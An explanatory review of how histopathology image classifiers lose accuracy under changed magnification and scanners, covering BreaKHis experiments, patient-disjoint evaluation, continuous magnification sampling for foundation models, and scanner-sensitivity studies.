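# Image classifiers under changed imaging conditions, and what domain generalisation methods recover

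## Imaging conditions, domains and how a drop in accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "benign tumour" and "malignant tumour". Developers usually build one by training a neural network on images that experts have already labelled. Its accuracy is the percentage of images it classifies correctly. Accuracy tends to be high for new images that resemble the training images, and lower for images acquired under different imaging conditions. In microscopy, these conditions include the magnification, scanner, stain and tissue preparation; in photography, they include the camera and lighting. Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that tries to prevent this loss of accuracy. Some of its methods, called meta-learning methods, imitate a change of conditions during training. The alternative is ordinary training,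 which often does better than one might expect.

### What a classifier learns from pixels

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image 700 pixels wide and 460 pixels high amounts to 966,000 numbers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, divide the network into two parts. A featurizer, φ, condenses the numbers into a shorter list of features, and a classifier in the narrow sense, w, turns the features into a prediction, so that f(x) = w(φ(x)). Nobody writes either part by hand. Standard training searches for the f that makes this average as small as possible:

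(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training images, xᵢ is one image, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ grows as the prediction gets further from the label. When the images come from several magnifications or hospitals, standard training includes them all in the same average. Most papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), but others call it "DeepAll" or "AGG".

The formula contains no term for where an image came from or why a feature predicts its label. A classifier can lower its average loss by using the shape of cell nuclei, but it can also do so by using a colour cast if the malignant slides in the training set happened to be stained in the same batch. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list texture statistics and object backgrounds among the correlations that networks commonly learn and that are prone to change outside the training data.

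### Domains and four kinds of shift

A domain is a set of images that share the same imaging conditions, for example all images taken at one magnification. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, give the mathematical version: a domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y), which states how often each image X occurs together with each label Y. Source domains supply the training images. The target domain is the unseen one on which the developer tests the model. Domain shift means that the two distributions differ, and since a joint distribution factorises in two ways, the difference can enter at four places:

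P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the images, as when two scanners render the same slide in different colours. Prior shift is a change in P(Y), the proportions of the classes. It occurs, for example, when a detector of dividing cells is trained on image tiles full of them and then applied to whole slides, where they are rare. Posterior shift is a change in P(Y | X), the label for a given image, as when two pathologists disagree about whether the same cell is dividing. Class-conditional shift is a change in P(X | Y), the appearance of a particular class. For example, cancer cells from late-stage patients may look different from those of early-stage patients, while the connective tissue around them looks the same.

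The categories overlap. P(X) is the average of P(X | Y) over the classes, weighted by their frequency, so a change in one class's appearance or frequency will normally change P(X) too. Some theoretical work, reviewed by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, uses "covariate shift" only for cases where P(Y | X) stays fixed. Real datasets often combine several shifts. In *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) find all four categories in MIDOG22, a collection of dividing cells and lookalikes from human and canine tumours.

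### Domain generalisation and domain adaptation

In domain generalisation, the developer has labelled images from one or more source domains and nothing from the target domain. In domain adaptation, the developer also has some target images, usually without labels. For example, a hospital that is about to replace its scanner can collect unlabelled images from the new machine and adapt its classifier to them, but a company that sells one classifier to hospitals from which it has no images has to rely on generalisation.

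Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, without target data, a method can succeed only if some statistical regularity holds in both the source domains and the target, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume. With several source domains, an algorithm can at least check what stays constant among them, which it cannot do with only one.

### Magnification and microns per pixel

Magnification is how much larger an image is than the object. For a digital image this is ambiguous, because the image has no fixed size until someone displays it. Microns per pixel (mpp), the width of tissue that one pixel covers, is the safer measure, and a smaller number means higher magnification. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two slide scanners that both operate at "40×", one of which produces 0.5 µm per pixel and the other 0.25.

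An image's sharpness depends on the lens as well as the pixel size. The review *Whole-slide imaging in hematopathology* gives the smallest distance at which two points remain distinguishable as R = 0.61λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture of the objective lens. Software can resample an image from 0.5 to 0.25 µm per pixel, but it cannot add detail that the lens failed to resolve. Shrinking a 700-pixel-wide image to 224 pixels, the input width of many networks, roughly triples its microns per pixel.

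Changing the magnification alters both the field of view and the apparent texture, as Ezuma and Medaiyese (2026) note in *Magnification-Invariant Image Classification via Domain Generalization and Stable Sparse Embedding Signatures*. A nucleus 10 µm across spans about 20 pixels at 0.49 µm per pixel and 200 pixels at 0.05. The coarser image shows less detail but far more of the surrounding tissue.

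### The BreaKHis dataset

Much of the research on magnification changes uses BreaKHis, a public collection of breast tumour images that Spanhol, Oliveira and colleagues (2016) introduced in *A Dataset for Breast Cancer Histopathological Image Classification*. It contains 7,909 images from 82 patients of a Brazilian pathology laboratory, all from 2014. The slides are stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the routine dyes that colour nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A pathologist chose a region of interest on each slide. The team photographed this region at the lowest magnification, taking about 24 images per patient, then took a similar number within it at each higher magnification.

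| Label | Objective lens | µm per pixel | Tissue width of one image | Benign | Malignant | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 4× | 0.49 | 343 µm | 625 | 1,370 | 68.7% |
| 100× | 10× | 0.20 | 140 µm | 644 | 1,437 | 69.1% |
| 200× | 20× | 0.10 | 70 µm | 623 | 1,390 | 69.1% |
| 400× | 40× | 0.05 | 35 µm | 588 | 1,232 | 67.7% |
| All | | | | 2,480 | 5,429 | 68.6% |

(The counts, lenses and pixel sizes come from Spanhol and colleagues; the tissue widths and percentages follow from them by arithmetic.)

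The "40×" of BreaKHis is a total magnification. Spanhol and colleagues list it as "visual" magnification and pair it with a 4× objective. Total magnification is objective times eyepiece, so the factor of ten implies a 10× eyepiece, although the paper does not mention one. The pixel size confirms this, since the camera's 6.5 µm pixels, divided by 3.3 for a relay lens and by 4 for the objective, give 0.49 µm. A slide scanner's "40×" refers to the objective alone. The BreaKHis images taken through a 40× objective are therefore those labelled "400×", and a scanner image at 0.25 µm per pixel falls between BreaKHis 40× and 100× in pixel size.

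This has misled later users. Kaiko.ai's benchmark page *BreakHis* lists the 40× images at 0.25 µm per pixel, about half the documented value. *Smart neural network and cognitive computing process for multi task nuclei detection* gives 0.1625 µm, which is 6.5 divided by 40. That calculation omits the relay lens and uses the total magnification instead of the objective's. Anyone who relies on the "40×" label when combining BreaKHis with scanner images risks a scale mismatch.

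The download page, *Breast Cancer Histopathological Database (BreakHis)* (2017), from the Federal University of Paraná (UFPR), also gives two sizes for the dataset. It opens with a figure of 9,109 images, but its table adds up to 7,909, as do the benign and malignant counts.

There are eight tumour types. The benign ones are adenosis (444 images), fibroadenoma (1,014), tubular adenoma (453) and phyllodes tumour (569). The malignant ones are ductal (3,451), lobular (626), mucinous (792) and papillary carcinoma (560). The images come from few patients, with 38 for ductal carcinoma but only five for lobular carcinoma and three for phyllodes tumour. The table in Spanhol and colleagues' paper lists three patients for tubular adenoma and seven for phyllodes tumour, but Kaiko.ai's *BreakHis* page, which describes the released files, lists at least seven for tubular adenoma and three for phyllodes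 tumour.

BreaKHis is a fairly clean test of domain shift because it is mainly the look of the images that changes between magnifications. The share of malignant images barely changes, so prior shift is small. Pathologists diagnosed each case as a whole, so the labels do not depend on magnification.

The class balance determines how accurate a classifier can be without using the image. Always answering "malignant" is right for 5,429 of the 7,909 images, or 68.6%. In the eight-type task, always answering "ductal carcinoma" is right for 3,451, or 43.6%. Spanhol and colleagues compute the fraction of each patient's images that the classifier gets right, then average those fractions over patients. On that measure, always answering "malignant" is right for 58 of the 82 patients, or 70.7%, so their own baseline results of 80% to 85% are about 9 to 14 points higher.

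A fairly high overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on one class. When Ezuma and Medaiyese trained a standard network without the 40× images and then tested it on those images, its accuracy was 86.7%. It correctly classified 95.9% of the malignant images but only 65.4% of the benign ones, labelling the rest malignant.

### Leaving one domain out and keeping patients apart

The usual experiment in domain generalisation is the leave-one-domain-out test. The researcher trains on all domains but one (the source domains), tests on the one left out (the target), repeats this for each domain and averages the results. With BreaKHis, this takes four runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also describe leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which is used for model selection. It holds back each source domain in turn to choose the settings and stopping point without access to the target. If the researcher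 instead picks settings by their accuracy on the target, the test no longer measures generalisation to an unseen domain.

Magnification experiments also need a patient-disjoint split, in which no patient has images in both the training and test sets. All four BreaKHis magnifications show the same regions of the same tumours, so a network trained on a patient's 100× and 200× images may classify that patient's 400× images correctly by recognising the patient's tissue or staining. Ezuma and Medaiyese first divide the patients into roughly 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. They then remove the held-out magnification from the training and validation sets and keep only that magnification in the test set.

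Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured how much accuracy changes when no patient has images in both the training and test sets. They used only the 200× images of BreaKHis, to exclude any effect of magnification. When images were divided at random, their network with a small neural classifier on top identified the eight tumour types with 94.0% accuracy on the test set. When patients were kept apart, accuracy was 64.4%. For benign against malignant, the figures were 99.4% and 92.4%. The larger gap for tumour types makes sense, because when three patients supply every image of a type, recognising the patient is nearly the same as recognising the type. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) also cites a prominent lung cancer model whose apparent performance fell sharply when Oner and colleagues re-analysed it with a patient-level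 split.

Having the same patients in the training and test sets can therefore add 7 to 30 points to a score, which is enough to hide a real drop in accuracy between magnifications.

### Accuracy on the target, the drop and the share recovered

Papers on domain generalisation report success in three ways that are easy to confuse. Accuracy on the target is the plain percentage of target images that the model classifies correctly. The drop is accuracy under the conditions seen in training minus accuracy under unseen conditions, in percentage points. The share recovered compares a new method with standard training:

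share recovered = (target accuracy of new method − target accuracy of standard training) ÷ (drop under standard training)

A method can have high accuracy on the target domain and still recover little of the drop. Suppose that standard training yields 95% accuracy on images from the source domains and 80% on the target, a drop of 15 points. A new method that yields 82% on the target recovers 2 of those points, or about 13% of the drop.

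The drop alone can make a method look better than it is, because a method can reduce its drop simply by becoming less accurate on the source domains. Suppose the new method in the invented example also lowers source accuracy from 95% to 90%. Its drop is now 8 points instead of the original 15, but its accuracy on target images is only 2 points higher than before.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, warns that comparing source accuracy with target accuracy mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the target. Its example is the detection of wheat heads in field photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder for any model to detect, including one trained on images from that region. A better comparison tests two models on the same target images,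 one trained on source images and the other ideally on target images alone. Target images are usually too few for this, so *WILDS* trains the second model on a mixture of source and target images where it can. For wheat, the mixture scored 63.3% and training without the target region scored 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points that cannot come from harder test images because both models were tested on the same ones.

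The same correction can change the invented example. Suppose a network trained with target images included reached only 88% on the target. The shift would then account for 8 of the 15 points lost and a harder target for the other 7, so the new method would have recovered 2 of the 8 points. For BreaKHis, the corresponding comparison is between a network trained on three magnifications and one trained on an equally large set that includes the fourth. Both are tested on the fourth magnification with the same unseen patients.

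Gains of two points are also hard to establish with 82 patients. In *MagViT*, Ashab, Kundu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on all four BreaKHis magnifications together and tested it on five patient-disjoint splits, so no magnification was new to it. Their final model had a mean accuracy of 91.9% by image, but it ranged from 88.1% to 96.6% across the splits because of the choice of test patients alone. Comparing two methods on identical splits removes part of this noise. Ashab and colleagues compared two versions of their network this way, with mean accuracies of 91.9% and 92.4%, and found no significant difference (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.81). However, the test has little power with only five splits. Even if one method were more accurate on all five, the two-sided p-value would be 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

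## Controlled tests of magnification change

Magnification is easier to vary than most other imaging conditions. A researcher can photograph one slide through several lenses, or resize one scan with software, while the tissue, stain and diagnosis stay the same. In early experiments, researchers trained a classifier on BreaKHis images at one magnification and tested it on images at another. More recently, researchers have tested foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very many images so that others can reuse their features. Performance drops in both kinds of experiment, by an amount that depends heavily on which magnifications the researchers compare.

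### What magnification does to the image

Many image networks begin with filters, small grids of weights that slide over the image and respond to local patterns such as edges or dark spots. A filter has a fixed width in pixels, so the width of tissue it covers changes with magnification. In *Deep Learning for Magnification Independent Breast Cancer Histopathology Image Classification*, Bayramoglu, Kannala and Heikkilä used a network whose first filters were 7 pixels wide. They cropped each BreaKHis image to a 460-pixel square and shrank it to 100 pixels. The width of one filter works out to about 16 µm of tissue in a 40× image, enough for a whole nucleus and its surroundings, but only 1.6 µm at 400×, a small part of a nucleus. If training at 40× produces a filter that responds to whole nuclei, the same filter will respond to something else at 400×.

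The field of view also shrinks as magnification rises, so a duct that fits inside a 40× image may extend far beyond the 400× one. Texture statistics change because the distance in pixels between neighbouring nuclei or fibres grows with magnification. Later layers of a network combine filter responses over wider areas and can compensate for some of these changes, but only if doing so helps the network classify the training images.

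Some diagnostic information exists only at certain scales. *Length-scale study in deep learning* describes a network that predicts brain metastasis from biopsy slides of early-stage lung cancer. The network's predictive power fell significantly once the smallest resolvable feature exceeded 5 µm, and it performed best with fields of view wider than 41 µm. This task therefore needs both fine detail and some surrounding tissue.

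Other tasks tolerate much coarser images. *Deep learning applications for differential diagnosis of lung cancer* (2022), a University of British Columbia thesis, looked for the coarsest resolution at which a classifier still performed acceptably. A classifier that told cancer from normal lung tissue needed only 64 µm per pixel, where its AUC was 0.980. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random cancer image a higher score than a random normal one. A classifier that also told two types of lung cancer apart needed 16 µm per pixel. A nucleus about 10 µm across is smaller than one pixel at either resolution, so these classifiers must have relied on larger structures.

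### Training at one BreaKHis magnification and testing at another

In 2016, Bayramoglu and colleagues warned that a classifier trained at one magnification might perform poorly at another, but they did not test this. Instead, they compared four separate networks, one for each magnification, with a single network trained on all four. On the first of their patient-disjoint splits, the single network scored 81.0%, 80.9%, 83.4% and 83.0% at 40×, 100×, 200× and 400×. The separate networks scored 79.4%, 78.7%, 83.7% and 80.8%.

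Mixing magnifications therefore seems to do little harm to performance. It is less clear whether it helps, because the single network also had about four times as many training images. The researchers also used 40× test images to choose the learning rate and the stopping point, which may have raised the scores.

A second version of their network predicted both malignancy and magnification. It was correct 80.1% of the time for magnification and 82.1% for malignancy, and its malignancy accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the version trained to predict malignancy alone. A network can therefore classify tumours at several magnifications while its features still contain information about the magnification of the image.

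Gupta and Bhavsar (2017), in *Breast Cancer Histopathological Image Classification*, ran the missing experiment. They measured colour and texture with fixed formulas, passed the measurements to 22 standard classifiers and took a majority vote, all without a neural network. They kept the training and test patients apart and averaged the results over five random splits. (The paper gives 58 training and 25 test patients, one more in total than BreaKHis contains.) The table gives the vote's accuracy in per cent, averaged over patients.

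| Training magnification | Tested at 40× | Tested at 100× | Tested at 200× | Tested at 400× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 84.9 | 83.2 | 81.2 | 70.5 |
| 100× | 87.4 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 88.7 |
| 200× | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 84.8 |
| 400× | 85.1 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 82.9 |

The four tests at the training magnification average 85.1%, and the twelve others average 84.2%. The 0.9-point drop comes entirely from training at 40× and testing at 400×, which scores 70.5%, about what a classifier would score by always answering "malignant". The other eleven tests average 85.5%, slightly more than the tests at the training magnification.

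Classifiers trained at 400× reached 82.9% on the 400× images, so the difficulty of those images does not explain this. One of the 22 classifiers, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 85.9% at 400× after training at 40×. That figure is optimistic because it is the best of 22 on the test images, but it shows that some patterns learned at 40× carry over to a tenfold change in scale. Elsewhere, the vote masked weaknesses in the individual classifiers. Their average accuracy fell by 2.7 points, from 81.4% at the training magnification to 78.7% at the others.

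Neural networks lost more accuracy in *Magnification Invariant Medical Image Analysis* (2023). Jeevan, Kurian and Sethi trained eight kinds of network from scratch at each BreaKHis magnification and tested each trained network at all four magnifications. Some were convolutional networks, which rely on sliding filters. Others were transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. The rest were token mixers, which combine information from the patches by simpler means. The table summarises six of the eight, with averages and drops calculated from the published accuracies.

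| Network | Type | Same magnification (%) | Other magnifications (%) | Drop (points) | Lowest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Convolutional | 95.5 | 87.4 | 8.1 | 78.2 (400× to 40×) |
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional | 92.9 | 87.7 | 5.1 | 82.2 (40× to 400×) |
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 89.1 | 85.8 | 3.3 | 69.0 (40× to 400×) |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 91.0 | 85.7 | 5.3 | 70.7 (40× to 400×) |
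| ConvMixer | Token mixer | 96.2 | 87.7 | 8.5 | 81.1 (40× to 200×) |
| MLP-Mixer | Token mixer | 90.7 | 85.7 | 5.0 | 78.2 (40× to 200×) |

All six networks averaged between 85.7% and 87.7% accuracy at unfamiliar magnifications. Their drops differ mainly because their accuracy at the training magnification differs. ViT-S/16 has the smallest drop but also the lowest accuracy at its training magnification, and it fell to 69.0% when trained at 40× and tested at 400×. Five of the six networks had their lowest score after training at 40×. ResNet-34 had its lowest score going from high to low magnification, so going from low to high is not always harder.

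WaveMix, another token mixer, was the most stable network that Jeevan and colleagues tested, and its accuracy never fell below 87%. They describe it as invariant to magnification, which is too strong, because after training at 40× it scored 96.0% at 40×, 93.8% at 100×, 87.1% at 200× and 90.7% at 400×. Jeevan and Sethi had also helped to design WaveMix. For this comparison they adjusted its width, depth and number of processing levels, while most of its competitors came in two or three ready-made sizes.

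The drops in this experiment may also overstate the effect of magnification. The paper divides the images at each magnification 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets, but does not mention keeping each patient's images in a single set. A network that recognises patients from its training images may lose part of that advantage when the magnification changes, which would add to the drop. Gupta and Bhavsar kept patients separate and found a much smaller drop, which fits this explanation, although their classifiers were too different for a direct comparison.

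The reported figures have two further problems. They are the best of three runs, and the results for ViT-S/16 and MLP-Mixer after training at 100× agree to two decimal places at all four test magnifications, which is probably a copying error.

### A model of what pretraining transfers between magnifications

Developers of pathology foundation models usually pretrain them without diagnostic labels. In DINOv2, a common method, the network learns to produce similar features for different crops of the same image. A much simpler classifier can then learn to predict diagnoses from these features, using a modest number of labelled images. The range of magnifications in pretraining therefore affects every classifier built on the model.

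Many developers sample equal numbers of image patches at four standard scales: 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 µm per pixel. Möllers, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined what happens between these scales. They began with a simple model of the training signal that reaches a scale y:

S(y) = ∫ p(x) K(x, y) dx, from x = 0.25 to x = 2.0

Here p(x) is the share of training patches at scale x, and K(x, y), called the kernel, is the assumed benefit of a patch at scale x for features at scale y. The signal at y is thus a weighted average over all the training patches, and nearby scales have the largest weights. The main kernel is

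K(x, y) = (min(x, y) / max(x, y))²

K equals the overlap between two fields of view. A patch 224 pixels wide covers twice the width of tissue at 1.0 µm per pixel as at 0.5, and therefore four times the area. If both patches have the same centre, the smaller one covers a quarter of the larger, so K is 0.25. Between 0.5 and 2.0 µm per pixel, K is one sixteenth, or 0.0625.

With equal sampling at the four standard scales, S(y) is the average of four kernel values. At 1.0 µm per pixel these are 0.06, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which average 0.39. At 1.5 µm per pixel they are 0.03, 0.11, 0.44 and 0.56, which average 0.29. The model therefore predicts a dip at 1.5, which has no training patches and is fairly far from the neighbouring scales.

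The remedy that *Mind the Gap* proposes is continuous magnification sampling. For each training patch, the software picks a target scale t at random from the whole range, then crops a larger area from a patch at a standard scale s and resizes it. The width of the crop is

crop width = 224 × t / s

The software makes a patch at 0.75 µm per pixel from one at 0.5 µm per pixel by cropping a region 336 pixels wide and shrinking it to 224 pixels wide. The region covers 168 µm of tissue before and after shrinking. The method requires no new slides and no change to the network.

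Sampling all scales uniformly raises the predicted signal at 1.5 µm per pixel from 0.29 to 0.50, but lowers it at the highest magnification, 0.25 µm per pixel, from 0.33 to 0.13. Uniform sampling from 0.25 to 2.0 takes only about one seventh of its patches below 0.5, while the standard method takes half its patches at 0.25 or 0.5. The 0.25 scale is also at the end of the range, so it has neighbouring scales on only one side.

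Möllers and colleagues derived two other distributions to control this trade-off. The centre-weighted distribution maximises the average of S(y) plus a term that rewards variety. Without that term, the best solution would take every patch from the middle of the range. The edge-weighted distribution maximises the lowest value of S(y) by taking extra patches near the two ends.

To test the model, they pretrained small transformers on patches from 200,000 slides, with three runs for each sampling method. They then measured the effective rank, which is the number of independent directions along which the features vary. The effective rank is 100 if the features vary equally along 100 directions, but close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

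Networks pretrained at a single scale lost up to 40% of their effective rank at distant scales. The decline was gradual, consistent with the model's assumption. Networks pretrained at the four standard scales did better overall but dipped between those scales, most deeply at 1.5 µm per pixel. Sampling scales continuously removed the dips. The model also predicted the correct order of the four multi-scale sampling methods, both by average effective rank across scales and by lowest effective rank.

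The researchers also tried a kernel that declines with the plain difference between two scales, 1 / (1 + |x − y|), which predicts shallower dips. They preferred the overlap kernel partly because it fitted the measured ranks better, so its agreement with those ranks is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide.

### Accuracy between the standard magnifications

A high effective rank is useful only if it improves classification, so Möllers and colleagues built two benchmarks with patches at the four standard scales and at 0.375, 0.75 and 1.5 µm per pixel. TCGA-MS has 67,200 patches from 128 slides and covers 16 tumour subtypes of the kidney, stomach, breast and connective tissue. BRACS-MS has 10,773 patches from 269 breast slides in six classes, ranging from benign tissue to invasive cancer. For BRACS-MS, software cut patches of increasing width around the same central point and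 resized them all to the same number of pixels. This isolates pixel size and field of view more cleanly than BreaKHis, where the lens changes too. It also leaves out the differences in focus and optics that come with a real change of microscope.

The researchers trained two simple classifiers on the pretrained features, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the training patches with the most similar features. They trained both on labelled patches at only the four standard scales and tested them on other patients at all seven. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of about 6% on TCGA-MS and 17% on BRACS-MS. The table gives the linear classifier's balanced accuracy beside the signal S(y) predicted by the formula.

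| µm per pixel | S(y), four scales | S(y), continuous | TCGA-MS, four scales (%) | TCGA-MS, continuous (%) | BRACS-MS, four scales (%) | BRACS-MS, continuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 33.1 | 34.1 |
| 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 19.2 | 21.3 | 37.1 | 38.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 39.4 | 40.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 22.4 | 25.9 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 25.8 | 26.8 | 45.9 | 46.6 |
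| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 22.9 | 26.5 | 47.9 | 48.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

On TCGA-MS, uniform continuous sampling raised accuracy by 3.5 points at 0.75 µm per pixel and 3.6 at 1.5. The centre-weighted version raised it by 4.4 points at 1.5, the largest improvement in the study. Accuracy at the standard scales did not fall. The gains are meaningful for a change in sampling alone, but every version still misclassified most patches in this 16-class task.

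The results on BRACS-MS depend on the classifier. At 1.5 µm per pixel, uniform continuous sampling gained 0.2 points with the linear classifier, well within the uncertainty, and 3.9 points with the nearest-neighbour classifier. With nearest neighbours on BRACS-MS, uniform continuous sampling also beat centre-weighted sampling at six of the seven scales, although the paper says that centre-weighted sampling was consistently better.

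The theory also fails at high magnification. It predicts that continuous sampling will be worse than the standard method at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 µm per pixel, but continuous sampling made the linear classifier slightly or clearly more accurate on both benchmarks. Edge-weighted sampling, which should help most at 0.25, did not clearly help there. Möllers and colleagues suggest that subtyping tumours may not require the finest cellular detail, and that counting dividing cells or finding microorganisms would be a better test.

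A model may have low accuracy at some scale because the images are harder, as with the crowded wheat heads in *WILDS*, rather than because its features are poor. Here, a patch may lack information needed for the diagnosis. On BRACS-MS, a patch at 2.0 µm per pixel is 448 µm wide, while one at 0.25 shows only the central 56 µm, a sixty-fourth of the area. Accuracy at 0.25 was about 13 points lower with the standard method and 14 points lower with continuous sampling. Much of this loss may come from the missing surroundings, which no pretraining method could restore, but the experiment cannot show how much.

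Continuous sampling raises accuracy on TCGA-MS from 22.9% to 26.5% at 1.5 µm per pixel. The models with and without continuous sampling receive the same patches, so the extra correct answers show that the patches contained information the model without it failed to use. If both models did badly, that would not show that the information was missing, because both may have the same weakness.

One would expect accuracy at 1.5 µm per pixel to be near the average of the accuracies at 1.0 and 2.0. On TCGA-MS, it was 2.3 points below that average with the standard method and almost exactly equal to it with continuous sampling. On BRACS-MS, with the nearest-neighbour classifier, it was 5.5 points below the average with the standard method and still 2.7 points below with continuous sampling. The remaining shortfall may come from the classifier itself, which had no labelled patches at 1.5. Using a model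 at an unusual magnification may therefore require labelled examples at that magnification as well as better pretraining.

### Published foundation models at different magnifications

Möllers and colleagues ran the same benchmarks on much larger published models. Virchow, Prov-GigaPath and UNI were pretrained mainly at 0.5 µm per pixel, and Virchow2 at all four standard scales. The first three became less accurate as the scale moved away from 0.5 µm per pixel. At 2.0 µm per pixel on TCGA-MS, they were up to 12 points behind Virchow2. All four models received the same patches, so missing information cannot explain the gap. But the models also differ in size and training data, so the gap may not be due entirely to magnification.

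Virchow2's performance dipped slightly between its training scales. The largest drops below a straight line joining the results at the neighbouring standard scales were 1.5 points on TCGA-MS, at 1.5 µm per pixel, and 1.4 points on BRACS-MS, at 0.375 µm per pixel. The dips were deeper in the small experimental networks, and the researchers suggest that Virchow2's larger size and more varied training data explain the difference. For a large model pretrained at several scales, then, performance falls much less between those scales than far outside their range.

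Continuous sampling has not yet had an equally controlled test in a large model, because Möllers and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain one. *DaX* (2026) includes continuous magnification in the pretraining of a pathology foundation model and reports strong results on a benchmark of 161 tasks from 44 public datasets. But it also starts from a model trained on natural images, adds robustness to stain and scanner differences, and allows input images of different sizes, so the overall scores do not show how much continuous magnification contributed.

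Magnification can also change which model looks best. Möllers and colleagues, some of whom belong to Aignostics, a company that helped develop Atlas, found that UNI2 was strongest at 0.25 to 0.5 µm per pixel, while Atlas did better at 1.0 to 2.0. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compared how a group of pathology models arrange the same images in their feature spaces. On one of two slide collections, a standard measure of agreement between the models fell from 0.555 at 5× to 0.498 at 20×, with a similar drop on the other. The models thus differ more when fine detail dominates the image, although this does not show which of them is more accurate.

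*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compared model rankings at 20× (patches 120 µm wide) and 40× (patches 60 µm wide). The rank correlation between the two was 0.71 to 0.78, so roughly one in seven to nine pairs of models changed order. All eight pathology models ranked above the models trained on natural images at both magnifications. The changes occurred among the leading pathology models, six of which did not differ significantly at 20×, so some of the reordering may be noise.

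## Losses observed across scanners, laboratories and hospitals

When a hospital adopts a classifier trained elsewhere, the scanner, stain, tissue preparation and patients usually all differ from those in the training data. The resulting losses range from a few percentage points to more than 30, and it is hard to tell which difference caused them. Scanning one slide on several machines gives the results that are easiest to interpret, because the tissue, stain and diagnosis stay the same.

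### One slide on several scanners

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 specimens on six machines from five manufacturers. The task was to predict from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. Laboratory tests had already established the correct answers. A foundation model converted each patch of the slide into features, and a small classifier, trained on 1,144 public slides, combined the features into one score. The team tested five foundation models this way on 224 of the specimens.

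For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the six scores by the size of their mean, then averaged over specimens. The result is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ / |μₘ|

Here M is the number of specimens, and σₘ and μₘ are the standard deviation and mean of the scores for specimen m. A CoV of zero means that each specimen got the same score on every scanner. The AUC in the table measures how well the scores separate tumours with the mutation from those without it.

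| Foundation model | AUC | CoV across six scanners | CoV between 20× and 40× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.116 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.125 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.174 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.117 |

Changing the scanner altered the scores about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much as changing the magnification on a single Leica machine. The most accurate model, H-Optimus-0, also varied least between scanners. In four of the five two-dimensional maps of the features, the scans grouped by scanner. UNI's map did not show this, yet the model's scores varied slightly more than Phikon's, so these maps can miss an effect that matters for predictions.

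A CoV of 0.4 cannot be converted into a loss of accuracy. The scores are logits, which are positive when the predicted probability of a mutation is above 50% and negative when it is below. A specimen whose scores range from 4 to 6 therefore gets the same prediction on every scanner. When a specimen's mean score is close to zero, dividing by it produces a very large CoV even if the scores barely differ. Carloni and colleagues report one AUC per model rather than one per scanner, so their experiment shows that scanners change the output but not how many more errors result. *SCORPION* (2025) allows finer comparisons, with 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, each aligned across scans from five machines.

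Final diagnoses can vary much less between scanners than raw scores do. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), researchers scanned the same prostate slides on three machines and compared the models' ISUP grades, which describe how aggressive a cancer looks. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It penalises a two-grade difference four times as heavily as a one-grade difference. The average kappa between pairs of scanners was 0.956 for a task-specific model, 0.929 for one built on Virchow2 and 0.905 for one built on UNI. Most slides received the same grade from all three scans, and most differences were of a single grade.

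Grading converts a continuous score into a few grades, which hides small changes. The tasks differ too, since pathologists grade prostate cancer by the visible arrangement of its glands, whereas the signs of an EGFR mutation are subtle. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can assign the same wrong grade on every scanner.

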